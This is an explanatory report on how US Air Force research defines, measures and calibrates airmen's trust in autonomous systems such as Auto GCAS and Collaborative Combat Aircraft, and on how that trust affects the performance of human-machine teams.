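# Trust in Autonomous Systems in the US Air Force and Its Effect on Team Performance

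## What trust in a machine means and why the Air Force made it a priority

The United States Air Force conducts research and sets policy on trust in autonomous systems, and it plans to fight with crews that combine airmen and machines able to make some decisions on their own. Software on the F-16 fighter already takes the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and companies are flight-testing the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters and carry out broad orders. The service also wants software to help plan operations in its command centers. An airman who trusts such a machine too little leaves a good tool unused or spends the time it could have saved checking everything it does, while one who trusts it too much fails to catch its errors.

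Air Force scientists have worked on trust in autonomous systems since about 2009, and it is still an open problem. Tucker (2026) wrote in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the service's future plans depend on whether they do, and that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents would take new doctrine, training and permissions.

### The vocabulary

Most of this research defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters, whether or not the first party can monitor or control it. The definition comes from the study of relations between people, and *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), an Air Force study of autonomy, applied it to machines. A pilot who looks down at a chart at night while the autopilot holds altitude has made herself vulnerable in this way, because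 if the nose drops, she will find out late.

Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior, such as leaving the autopilot on or acting on a warning it gives. The two often go together, but a pilot can distrust an autopilot and leave it on because a failed radio is taking up all her attention, and another can trust it completely and fly by hand for practice. Even specialists blur this distinction. Giardina, in *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*, quotes Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), as saying that a driver who has cruise control and uses it obviously trusts it. That does not quite follow from the definition of trust Lyons gives in the same interview, willingness to be vulnerable, because the driver may have a foot hovering over the brake.

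Calibrated trust matches how well the machine performs a given task in a given situation. A pilot with calibrated trust lets the autopilot fly the cruise and takes over for a landing in winds beyond its limits. Overtrust is trust beyond what the machine's performance warrants. Zacharias and colleagues give the case of a DC-10 airliner that touched down about halfway along a runway at Kennedy Airport, some 50 knots too fast, probably because of a faulty automatic throttle; the crew were apparently not watching the airspeed. Undertrust is trust below what the machine's performance warrants, as when a pilot switches off a reliable warning system because of one false alarm. Low trust in an unreliable machine is appropriate, so increasing trust is not a sensible goal by itself.

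Automation does what its designers programmed it to do. A flight computer follows the waypoints the crew entered, even if they lead into a thunderstorm. Autonomy chooses how to reach a goal in situations nobody fully foresaw. For example, an uncrewed jet with orders to search an area picks a new route when an unexpected radar comes on. The boundary between the two is loose. In the first volume of the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), chief scientist Mica Endsley described autonomy as "well-designed and highly capable automation". She gave automatic recovery from an impending ground collision as an example of automation, and a few pages later used the F-16's version as an example of full autonomy.

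Workload is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as time pressure and effort. Reprogramming the flight computer for a different runway in the last minutes before landing scores much higher than watching it hold a course over the ocean. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For a pilot, that could mean reading the fuel gauge, understanding that there is too little fuel for the planned route, and foreseeing that the aircraft will not reach its tanker.

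In a human-autonomy team, people and machines have interdependent roles and a shared goal, as when a drone searches ahead with its radar and the pilot behind it decides what to attack. Team performance is how well the team does as a whole, measured by results such as targets correctly identified, time taken or aircraft lost. Transparency is how far a system shows its user what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. A drone could do this by displaying its chosen route and the radar it is avoiding. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a pilot might shut down the engine named on the warning display although the gauges point to the other one.

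### Dahm's problem: too many states to test

Trust in autonomy reached the top of the Air Force's research agenda in 2010 because of budget concerns. In *Technology Horizons* (2010), the service's plan for two decades of science and technology, chief scientist Werner Dahm named manpower as the largest cost that research could reduce. Drones still needed many people. According to FlightGlobal, General Norton Schwartz, the service's chief of staff, counted 185 people for one continuous patrol of four MQ-9 drones, including 83 to analyze or manage the data the drones sent down. Machines that needed less human direction could reduce those numbers and act faster than an enemy who plans and decides at human speed.

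The obstacle was proving that the software would work. Before the Air Force certifies flight software, engineers verify that it meets its specification and validate that it does the job in the conditions it will face. Dahm wrote that a highly adaptive system could meet so many possible inputs that engineers could never test more than a negligible fraction of them. Even a program that takes only 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2<sup>100</sup> possible combinations, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 3,000 times the age of the universe, and a real aircraft has far more than 100 inputs.

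Engineers also cannot easily infer how software will behave between the conditions they have tested. They can estimate a wing's performance at 350 knots from measurements at 300 and 400, because airflow mostly changes smoothly. But Lee Pike, a verification researcher at the firm Galois, told FlightGlobal that a change in a single bit can change a program's whole behavior.

Dahm concluded that, without suitable methods, only fairly low levels of autonomy could be certified, and that the Air Force had to develop ways of establishing "certifiable trust in autonomy". He also worried that an adversary could skip certification and field more autonomous weapons sooner. In August 2010, he said the service lacked even a broad understanding of how to do this (Mayer, 2010, *Chief Scientist describes future technology*). When Air & Space Forces Magazine asked where he would put extra research money,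 he answered that establishing this trust was "the highest priority, for sure".

He thought a solution might take a decade or more. Fifteen years later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, was still urging the Pentagon to develop testing that could keep pace with AI and autonomy.

### Endsley's five difficulties

Dahm's plan focuses on the trust of the officials who certify an aircraft and hardly mentions the pilot. Endsley, who had studied how people lose track of the machines they supervise, shifted the focus to the airman in 2015. She drew on about four decades of experience with automation, mostly in aviation, to list five difficulties.

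Brittle software was one reason the Air Force made trust a priority. Such software works well in the situations its designers anticipated but needs a person to handle the rest, and an enemy in war will look for situations they did not anticipate.

The next was loss of situation awareness. People who oversee automation fall "out of the loop", so they are slow to notice that something has gone wrong and then slow to work out what. Endsley gave three causes. Displays often show little about the state of the system. People are bad at monitoring, and their attention can slip after as little as 30 minutes. They also take in less when they watch passively than when they act.

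Automation also adds workload, often when the crew is already busy. It tends to reduce work in cruise, when the crew has little to do, and increase it around takeoff and landing. Some of the added work is hard to see because it consists of thinking about what the machine is doing.

Decisions can also become slower, because airmen weigh a recommendation alongside what they already know instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. Good advice can help them, but bad advice strongly biases them toward the wrong answer. Endsley preferred software that criticizes a plan after the airman has made it, because advice that comes after a decision cannot bias it.

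The last problem was poorly calibrated trust, which largely follows from the others. A brittle system performs well in some situations and badly in others, so an airman has to know which kind of situation this is to judge how far to trust the system. An airman who is out of the loop does not know.

Endsley sorted the factors that affect trust into three groups. System factors include the system's validity and reliability, how reliable the user thinks it is, how recently it failed, and how understandable, predictable and timely it is. Individual factors include a person's general willingness to trust and confidence in doing the task without help. Situational factors include time pressure, workload, the effort involved and competing tasks. Many of these factors don't depend on the quality of the system, so a tired pilot with several other tasks may rely on a poor system, and a pilot who is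 confident of managing without help may refuse a good one.

Endsley wrote that trust is "lost quickly and slow to return after a problem is experienced". If a system that works 99 times in 100 happens to fail, the pilot will undertrust it for some time, even though it is as reliable as before. Endsley was summarizing earlier studies, which dealt mostly with aids far simpler than a machine that picks its own tactics.

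In her account, trust is also only one of five conditions that make airmen more willing to hand over a task. They are also more willing when they can verify the machine's work as it happens, when the risk is low or they can limit it, when they need something only the machine can do, and when the machine is easy to work with and predict. An airman under fire may therefore rely on a machine simply out of need, which is another reason not to infer trust from behavior.

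The 2019 volume, produced under Endsley's successor Greg Zacharias, repeated the five difficulties and proposed remedies. Zacharias and colleagues wanted machines that approach a problem roughly as a competent person would, or at least let the user trace their reasoning. They also wanted machines that monitor their own faults and surroundings, interfaces that feel natural, and joint training in which airmen learn where a system stops being dependable. They warned that trust differs from person to person and changes over time, so designers cannot settle it once and for all.

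### Switches, numbers and accidents

The Air Force also has practical reasons to care about trust, because airmen can switch a machine off or refuse its advice. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) reports that the first year of AFRL's surveys of F-16 pilots found some units flying with the ground-collision software turned off. At an Air & Space Forces Association panel, *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (AFA, 2026), the Space Force acquisition executive Shannon Pallone described a system from which her team had to remove the automation because battle managers could not understand how it arrived at its answers. It became usable again once the battle managers could explain its reasoning to their bosses.

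The number of aircraft each pilot must direct is another reason trust matters. A person flies a Predator or Reaper drone with a stick and throttle. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter acquisition, told the same panel that one pilot must be able to call plays for four Collaborative Combat Aircraft at once. A pilot who checked every turn they made would be doing four extra jobs while flying a fighter. *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot's article in War on the Rocks, compares the new role to that of a dog handler.

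Misplaced trust kills people. Zacharias and colleagues describe the risk as expected loss, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by the loss it would cause. A warehouse robot rarely fails, and when it does, it drops a pallet. A weapon operates in contested, uncertain conditions where failure is likelier and may kill people. Their two examples of fatal accidents are both civilian. In one, a DC-10 flew into Mount Erebus in Antarctica on wrong navigation data. This is an awkward example of overtrust, since the error was already in the data the crew loaded and the equipment followed it correctly. In the other, a Tesla on autopilot failed to identify a tractor trailer across its path while the driver was reportedly watching a movie. Accident investigators blamed the truck driver for not yielding and the Tesla driver for relying too much on the automation. They also faulted the car's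 design for letting him disengage from driving for so long. Undertrust can be as deadly but is harder to see, because switching off a system that prevents crashes isn't investigated until a crash happens.

### Attitude or proof

AFRL's research on trust covers both whether people trust a machine and whether the machine deserves it. Lyons traces the program through a series of workshops, from one on trust in cyberspace in 2009 to a meeting of 40 experts on autonomous systems in 2012, which led to a research initiative and several grants. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which pays for the service's basic science, funds a "Trust and Influence" portfolio. At Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, psychologists in the 711th Human Performance Wing survey pilots about equipment in service and run laboratory experiments on how personality, multitasking, or false alarms versus missed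 ones affect people's trust. Lyons's list of trust research also includes engineering work on whether machines deserve trust. The munitions directorate works on verifying and validating weapons that cooperate with one another, and the aerospace directorate works on certifying autonomous vehicles.

*Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025) warns testers that people often confuse or misquote the definitions of trust and trustworthiness. JFAC, a Pentagon body concerned with assurance, uses "trustworthiness" for how much a party deserves trust and "trustwillingness" for how much trust another party gives it. It defines calibrated trust as the alignment of the two.

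David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center, argues for putting proof first. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) defines a system as trustworthy if it dependably does its job when employed correctly, dependably avoids doing harm, and is dependably employed correctly by the people who will actually work with it. Someone in authority must then have enough justified confidence in this to permit the system's use. To provide that confidence, Tate uses an assurance case, a set of explicit arguments, each with its evidence, that the system is good enough for a stated purpose. He objects to talk of "building in" trust because a commander, a pilot, Congress and the public each need different evidence. He compares the present to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how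 much weight it could carry.

Pilots base their trust on the flights they have seen. Even after a hundred flights without a failure, the failure rate could be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence, which is far too high for an aircraft. When the failures that matter are rare, a crew cannot tell from experience alone whether its trust is calibrated.

*Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (Plummer, 2025) argues the opposite. It starts with machines that passed their tests and then sat unused or broke down, such as radios that did well in the lab but overheated in the field. Plummer, a former Army officer and defense official now at an advocacy group, sees engineers, lawyers and operators competing to define "trustworthy". Plummer argues that engineers would produce secure but brittle systems, lawyers would focus on who could be blamed, and only operators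 would ask whether they would stake their lives on a system. Plummer therefore wants operators' trust to be the deciding standard, formally assessed before any AI system enters production.

The disagreement is narrower than Plummer's title suggests. Plummer would ask whether a system works over poor communications, whether it lightens the user's mental load, whether people can connect it to their other equipment without an engineering degree, and whether it fails gracefully. Testers could measure most of that. Tate considers a machine untrustworthy if people cannot use it properly. Both would reject a system that passes every test but that crews ignore.

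Tate and Plummer disagree about systems that crews like but whose failure rate nobody can establish. Tate would keep such a system out of service until the evidence exists. Plummer fears that the evidence may never come and that rivals who accept more risk will get ahead in the meantime, as Dahm worried in 2010. Tate's position is stronger for armed aircraft, because crews that trust a machine too much feel no different from crews that trust it correctly. But much of the evidence he wants can come only from crews using the machine, so in practice the two kinds of work have to go on together. The Pentagon took a step in that direction in 2023 with a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) says the center develops methods for assuring that AI is trustworthy, with an emphasis on how people and machines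 interact.

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, gave the current statement of the priority at the AFA panel on February 25, 2026. Asked to sum up his five-year vision in a sentence, he described "creating high trust human machine teams" whose lethality, speed and adaptability would grow exponentially. High trust is a different goal from the accurate trust Endsley called for in 2015, and a riskier one if taken literally. But his method was close to hers. He wanted to give machines one narrow decision at a time, so that an airman could check the inputs and outputs and judge whether the answer made sense.

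## How trust changes what a human and machine crew achieves

Trust is an attitude, so it can change what a crew achieves only by changing what the people in the crew do. A machine's performance raises or lowers an airman's trust in it, which makes the airman more or less likely to rely on it, and that reliance helps or hurts the result. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, the final report on a grant from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, treats trust as a link between what a system can do and how well people perform with it.

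Trust affects a crew's performance in three ways. It influences which of the machine's recommendations a pilot accepts, how much attention she diverts from other tasks to check the machine, and how the crew hands over tasks, including whether she assigns the search to a drone at all and how often she takes it back. More trust can help in one way and hurt in another at the same time. A pilot who stops cross-checking a drone's radar has more time to plan the attack, but she will take longer to notice if the radar fails.

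### A constructed example: targets and decoys

The numbers in this example are invented and describe no real system. An aid labels each radar contact as a target or a decoy, and its label is right with probability *p*. The pilot accepts the label or overrides it. He catches a share *c* of the aid's errors and wrongly overrides a share *w* of its correct calls. Because there are only two labels, overriding a wrong one always gives the right one. The crew's accuracy is therefore

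*p* + *c*(1 − *p*) − *wp*

Suppose the aid labels 90 percent of contacts correctly, and the pilot catches half its errors but wrongly overrides 5 percent of its correct labels. Out of 1,000 contacts, the aid gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The pilot corrects 50 of the errors but overrides 45 of the correct labels, so the crew gets 905 right. A pilot who accepted every label would get 900 right, and one who ignored the aid and was right 75 percent of the time would get 750.

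The pilot's overrides gained the crew only five more correct calls per thousand contacts than the aid made alone. If the pilot wrongly overrode 6 percent of the aid's correct calls instead of 5, the crew would get 896 right, fewer than the aid's 900.

Overriding helps only when it corrects more errors than it introduces. This requires *c*(1 − *p*) > *wp*, or equivalently *c*/*w* > *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the aid's calls that are right, and *c* and *w* are the chances that the pilot overrides a wrong call and a right call, respectively. If the aid is right 60 percent of the time, the pilot must be more than 1.5 times as likely to override a wrong call as a right one. The ratio must exceed 9 for an aid that is right 90 percent of the time, and 99 for one that is right 99 percent of the time. The pilot must be more discerning to improve on a better aid, because there are fewer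 errors to catch and more correct calls to spoil.

| What the pilot does | Aid right 60% of the time | Aid right 90% | Aid right 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every call | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| Catches half the errors, spoils 5% of correct calls | 77% | 90.5% | 94.6% |
| Ignores the aid and is right 75% of the time | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Overtrust pushes *c* toward zero, and undertrust raises *w*. Which one hurts performance more depends on whether the pilot or the aid is better at the task. With the 90 percent aid, total overtrust lowers the crew's performance by half a point compared with the discerning pilot, and total undertrust lowers it by more than 15. With the 60 percent aid, total overtrust lowers it by 17 points and total undertrust by only 2.

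The formula also shows that matching trust to an aid's reliability can lower accuracy. Patton's (2023) psychology dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, describes probability matching, in which people agree with an aid about as often as it is right. If a pilot follows nine in ten calls from an aid that is right 90 percent of the time, without knowing which to doubt, he rejects 10 percent of the correct calls and catches 10 percent of the errors, and the crew's accuracy falls to 82 percent. A pilot who knows the aid's overall reliability can decide whether to follow it by default, but he can improve on it only if he knows where it fails. According to Patton, people more often use an aid even less than its reliability warrants, because they underestimate it, and crews often end up less accurate than the aid alone.

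The example weighs all errors equally, but a commander would not, because missing a real target and wasting a missile on a decoy have different consequences. The two kinds of error also affect people differently. Patton reports that people respond late or not at all to an alarm that gives many false alerts. When an alarm misses things, they stop assuming that silence means nothing is wrong, and they keep checking the task it monitors.

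### The time that checking takes

Suppose, still in the constructed example, that 100 contacts appear in ten minutes. Accepting a label takes 2 seconds and checking one takes 10. A pilot who checks every label has time for 60 contacts and sorts about 54 correctly, leaving 40 unsorted. A pilot who accepts every label sorts 90 correctly in under three and a half minutes.

Now suppose the 90 percent is an average. The aid is right on 98 percent of the clear contacts and 82 percent of the ambiguous ones, and there are 50 of each. Checking only the ambiguous ones and accepting the rest takes exactly ten minutes, and the crew gets about 92 right. If the pilot spends the same effort checking the clear ones, the crew gets 88, which is worse than no checking at all. The two pilots might give the aid identical trust ratings. (The example flatters the first one, since contacts that are ambiguous to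 the aid are probably hard for the pilot too.)

Studies of where people look support the link between trust and checking. Muir and Moray found in 1996 that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found the same, but only for trust in how well the system performs. Trust in how it works, or in the purpose behind it, made no measurable difference to where people looked. Patton puts the average correlation between trust and eye movements toward the automation at −0.31, so trust accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation between people in how much they look.

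In one experiment that Patton reviews, people looked at the automated task less as they got busier, although their trust in the automation and their reliance on it stayed the same. In a busy cockpit, looking at the automation less is therefore a poor sign of trust.

An aid may not save time once people check its work. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled the three studies that had timed clinicians with and without a language model. Clinicians using the model were 0.4 minutes slower on average, with a margin of error from about four minutes faster to five minutes slower. Medicine is very different from flying, but clinicians, like aircrew, are responsible for the result and have reason to check.

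### How closely trust ratings predict reliance

The machine's own performance is the strongest known influence on trust. A 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues pooled 142 studies of trust in robots, with 7,458 participants. As *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports, trust correlated at 0.60 with the robot's performance. It correlated at 0.27 with the operator's ability and also with features of the team, at 0.22 with personal characteristics such as a general willingness to trust, and at 0.17 with the task.

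Trust predicts reliance much less well. Muir and Moray reported that operators used the automation they trusted and rejected what they distrusted, and proposed using trust ratings to predict whether a person or a machine should do a task. Patton's table of published results lists two correlations between trust and use from that study, 0.71 and −0.16, each from only six people.

Patton's review covered 14 articles that measured trust by questionnaire and reliance by behavior. The average correlation between the two was 0.15, and individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. At 0.15, differences in trust explain about 2 percent of the differences in how much people rely on an aid. Patton and Wickens (2024) reached the same conclusion in the published version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*. They also found that in experiments that varied the machine's reliability,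 better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance.

Trust is still relevant. Most of the correlations compare people who used the same machine, so the differences in trust come largely from temperament and mood. Trust could matter little among twenty pilots using the same aid and still matter a great deal when comparing an aid that everybody trusts with one that nobody does. Patton also cites several studies in which trust statistically explained part of the effect of reliability on reliance, and one in which changing only people's beliefs about the machine's reliability moved both trust and reliance in the same direction as the beliefs.

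Recent work on AI also suggests that trust is a weak guide to reliance. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment on conversational AI, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted reliance, and the effect was small. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who said they had little trust in AI answers, citing made-up facts and weak mathematics, but relied on them heavily because an AI is easy to approach. In *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026) found across 40 studies that trust and attitudes predict the intention to use AI, but people often don't act on their intentions.

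The evidence closest to military flying comes from *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a study of 17 US Army aviators. Each aviator flew four simulator trials of about five minutes, monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources at the same time. They could switch on automation for any task at any time, and a prompt offered it when their performance dropped. They filled in a questionnaire on their general willingness to trust technology before the trials, and another on their trust in this automation after each trial.

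Neither questionnaire predicted how much the aviators used the automation, and neither did its reliability, which the researchers set at 70 percent in some trials and 90 percent in others. Aviators who used it more did score better, by about one point for every additional 10 percent of the time they left it on, but they didn't report less workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation. With 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust. The lack of an effect from reliability is more troubling, because aviators who use a 70 percent aid and a 90 percent aid equally have not calibrated their reliance, regardless of their questionnaire answers.

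### Handing tasks over

The type of task and the workload did predict use of the automation in that study. Aviators switched it on unprompted in 59 of 68 trials for resource management and in 51 for tracking, both of which need constant attention, but in only about 25 each for communications and system monitoring. They were more likely to accept a prompt to use it when their workload was high. They also left it on longer when they had chosen it themselves than when they had followed a prompt, which suggests that a crew will keep a handover it initiated.

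Shaw studied the opposite case, in which people take work back. Thirty participants defended a no-fly zone in a seven-minute simulation. Each controlled four drones in one sector, and an autonomous partner controlled four in the other. Every participant started with $50. Half would lose $10 if they scored below a set mark, and the other half would lose $40. The scoring discouraged participants from intervening in the partner's sector, where a red enemy earned 50 points if the partner destroyed it and 30 if the participant did.

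Participants with $40 at stake intervened in the partner's sector more often, but their scores were not significantly higher. Shaw concludes that people under high risk may rely too little on automation and give themselves needless work. But the high-stakes group also let fewer enemies through overall, and more enemies got through in the partner's sector than in the participants' own, so some of the distrust may have been warranted. Shaw also counted interventions as a measure of low trust, although people with more money at stake might intervene more often at the same level of trust.

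The study still shows how the rules for handing over affect the result. The points system made an intervention that saved the zone look like a mistake, but a commander who cared only about the zone would have scored it differently.

### Whether the pair beats the better partner

A crew that does better with a machine than without it may still do worse than the machine alone. In the latest and largest meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read experiments on people working with generative AI. By late October, the analysis included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than the better of the two working alone.

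The same researchers had found nearly the same pattern in 2024, in 106 experiments that mostly used older kinds of AI. Pairs scored 0.64 above people alone and 0.23 below the better partner alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes from that earlier work that pairs beat the human by 0.46 when the human was the better partner, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. In the constructed example, the discerning pilot likewise adds 17 points to an aid that is right 60 percent of the time, less often than the pilot alone, and takes more than 4 points away from an aid that is right 99 percent of the time.

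The older result may apply better to the Air Force than the newer one, because the 2026 analysis left out simple classifiers and rule-based aids, which make up much of military decision support. The comparison is also slightly biased against the human-machine pairs, because picking the better of the two partners' scores after the fact favors whichever partner got lucky, and luck can change scores considerably in small experiments.

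Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the work. They caution that they were comparing separate experiments, which may differ in other ways. The finding still makes sense, because when each partner has its own part of the job, nobody has to decide call by call whether to override, and the pilot in the example loses most of his gains through those decisions.

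Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the 2024 result is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They recoded all 74 papers behind it and found that the typical experiment was a single session of 30 trials with no practice. Only 10 papers included conditions in which people found out whether they had been right. Pairs with this feedback scored 0.12 above the better partner and pairs without it scored 0.17 below, although neither figure differs clearly from zero.

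The gap between pairs with and without feedback was wider when the AI explained itself. With explanations but no feedback, pairs scored 0.31 below the better partner working alone. With both, they scored 0.30 above, though the second estimate rests on only 24 comparisons. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so the evidence is suggestive at best. If the pattern holds, it matters for air crews, because a pilot in combat may never learn whether the contact he ignored was a decoy. He would have to learn where the aid fails beforehand, in simulators and debriefings where somebody knows the answer.

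### Why trust and performance rise together

Crews with more trust in their machine often perform better, but both the trust and the performance may simply reflect the machine's reliability. Suppose two squadrons have different aids, one right 95 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, and every pilot accepts every call. The first squadron will score higher and report more trust, so trust and performance will correlate strongly across the two squadrons even though trust didn't change what any pilot did. A briefing that raised trust in the second squadron would leave its score at 70 percent.

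A robot's performance and people's trust in it correlate at 0.60, so a link between trust and team performance may partly reflect how well the machine works. Team performance can also affect trust, since people who have just done well with a machine will probably rate it higher afterwards. A hard mission can lower both trust and scores.

Researchers can separate the two by keeping the machine the same and changing only the trust. Shaw's group did this with 161 students, who each supervised four simulated drones that labeled vehicles in photographs as enemy or friendly. For some students all four drones were always right, while for others one drone was right only 70 percent of the time. The students could look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking.

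Students who did not know the accuracy rates rated the faulty drone and the three perfect ones about equally, so the faulty drone had lowered trust in the others. Telling students the rates beforehand, and whether each answer was right, helped them distinguish the drones much better in their ratings, but their accuracy hardly improved. This result does not fit the usual argument that better-calibrated trust improves performance.

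A second experiment changed only the description of the partner. Sixty people defended ships from missiles with a partner they believed to be human or autonomous, and the researchers described the partner as either a teammate or a tool. People who heard "teammate" reported more trust, cohesion and confidence, but their scores were no different from those of people who heard "tool".

In a follow-up with another sixty participants, the researchers replaced the label with an exercise in which the participant and the partner set goals and clarified roles, and compared it with a session of cooperative Tetris. The exercise raised both trust and scores. The higher scores may not have come from trust, because agreeing on who does what can improve a score by itself, and trust had risen without any gain in the earlier experiment. Together, the experiments suggest that changing how a crew divides its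 work is more likely to improve its performance than changing how it feels about the machine.

### What the questionnaires ask

Most of these findings depend on people reporting their own trust. The most cited instrument is the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. It has 12 statements, some expressing trust and some distrust, that people rate from 1 to 7 after using a system. Researchers may combine the ratings into one score or score trust and distrust separately. The Adapted Propensity to Trust in Technology Questionnaire has six items and measures a person's general tendency to trust technology before they use the system. Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale, which measures trust in robots, has a 14-item short form. Patton cites a review of more than 30 ways to measure trust, including eye movements, heart rate and other physiological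 signals.

Ranes and colleagues found that aviators with a higher general tendency to trust also rated the automation higher afterwards. This suggests that the questionnaires measure an attitude, which makes their failure to predict use harder to attribute to poor measurement.

Self-report trust surveys probably don't fit human-autonomy teams well. Designers wrote them for people judging other people or automation, and neither case matches a drone that chooses its own route toward a shared goal. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming (2025)*, a study presented to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, tested how well such surveys measure trust in human-autonomy teams, because the surveys may miss what is particular to those teams.

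In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) write that people picture robots differently and read the same word on a form differently. They also divide trust into capability, predictability and integrity. A question about reliability covers capability and predictability at most. A pilot might think a drone excellent at finding radars but doubt that it would break off an attack when civilians appeared, and one overall score would average the two judgments.

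Surveys given after a mission also capture how people feel at the end, and questions during the mission interrupt the work. Webb and Hunt consider pop-up surveys useful for checking other measures in experiments but unwelcome on a real mission. They prefer to measure behavior, such as how often a person intervenes, as do Ranes and colleagues. However, this measures reliance, and using it to measure trust assumes a close link between the two. Patton found that link to be weak.

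### How people lose and regain trust

Endsley wrote in 2015 that people lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. According to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, the 2021 meta-analysis also found that bad experiences lower trust more than equally good ones raise it. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), Williams, Chapman and colleagues tested how general this pattern is. Their 51 participants supervised a simulated formation of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants could spread the formation out to cover ground faster or draw it in to detect survivors more reliably, and they reported each rise or fall in their trust as it happened.

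The researchers then fitted a simple equation to each person's trust. Trust at the next moment equals a fraction of present trust, plus a multiple of the system's recent performance, plus a constant. The fraction and the multiple can differ depending on whether the system is doing better or worse than expected, so trust can fall and rise at different rates.

About a third of the participants lost trust quickly and gained it slowly, while about 8 percent did the reverse. The other 59 percent seemed to gain and lose trust at roughly equal rates, although in the equation for that group the coefficient for bad performance was still about 2.7 times the one for good performance. Endsley's rule therefore fits a large minority well and most other people to a lesser degree. Trust may also change differently during a search that finds survivors one at a time than after a single frightening failure.

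In the constructed example, a fall in trust lowers the crew's accuracy even when the machine hasn't changed. Suppose the aid, which is right 90 percent of the time, makes one glaring mistake, and for the next hour the pilot overrides 15 percent of its correct calls instead of 5 percent. His extra suspicion may also help him catch 60 percent of its errors instead of 50 percent. The crew's accuracy still drops from 90.5 percent to 82.5 percent and stays there until his trust returns.

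Steady success rebuilds trust, but researchers have found no reliable way to speed up the process. Webb and Hunt, summarizing earlier reviews, say that apologies from a robot work better soon after the failure than later, that explanations work less well when the failure was severe, and that results for denials and promises are mixed. In one of their own experiments, 22 people each searched a room with two robots, and the researchers deliberately cut communications for a time. One participant said afterwards, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust."

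The opposite treatment, which researchers call trust dampening, lowers trust before it does damage. Its simplest form is a timely warning that the machine is about to face conditions it handles badly. Such a warning is more useful than an apology to a pilot deciding which contacts to check.

### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt argue that teams should aim for just enough trust to do the task at hand. They call this satisficing trust, from the economists' word for settling on what is good enough. How much trust a task requires depends on the situation, so a level that was ample an hour ago may be too low now, even if the robot has made no mistakes. A slow rover mapping an empty building requires little trust, while an unreliable drone flying near civilians requires more than its performance can justify.

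Webb and Hunt argue that when trust falls short, the team can build it up or reduce the trust that the task requires. To reduce the trust required, a person can take more control of the robot or do the task instead. They propose settling the rules for this before the mission: which tasks the robot does alone, which it does under supervision, what triggers a change, and who answers for the outcome. They think the robot should always pass some decisions to a person, such as whether to watch a target or help a civilian escape.

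Satisficing trust is high enough for the job, whereas calibrated trust matches the machine's performance. If a task needs more trust than the machine deserves, a commander who thinks only about getting the job done might brief the crew until they overtrust it. Webb and Hunt's approach avoids this by allowing for dampening trust and taking back control, but it works only if the team knows how well the machine performs in that situation. It therefore needs the test evidence Tate asks for as much as the Air Force's older approach does.

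Their fuller plan, in which software estimates each person's trust during the mission and adjusts the robot's behavior to suit, is a proposal that has not yet had a full trial. It also depends on inferring trust from signs such as intervention and movement, and there is little evidence that these signs are reliable. A squadron could already write the rules for handing over control, using test data on where the machine fails, without estimating pilots' trust or asking them about it.

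## Auto GCAS: the system that takes the controls to avoid a crash

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that takes the controls of a fighter about to fly into the ground, pulls it up and gives the controls back to the pilot. It entered service on the F-16 in September 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019. The pilot gets no advice to accept or reject, so trust can affect the result only through whether the pilot leaves the system on and how the pilot flies knowing it is there.

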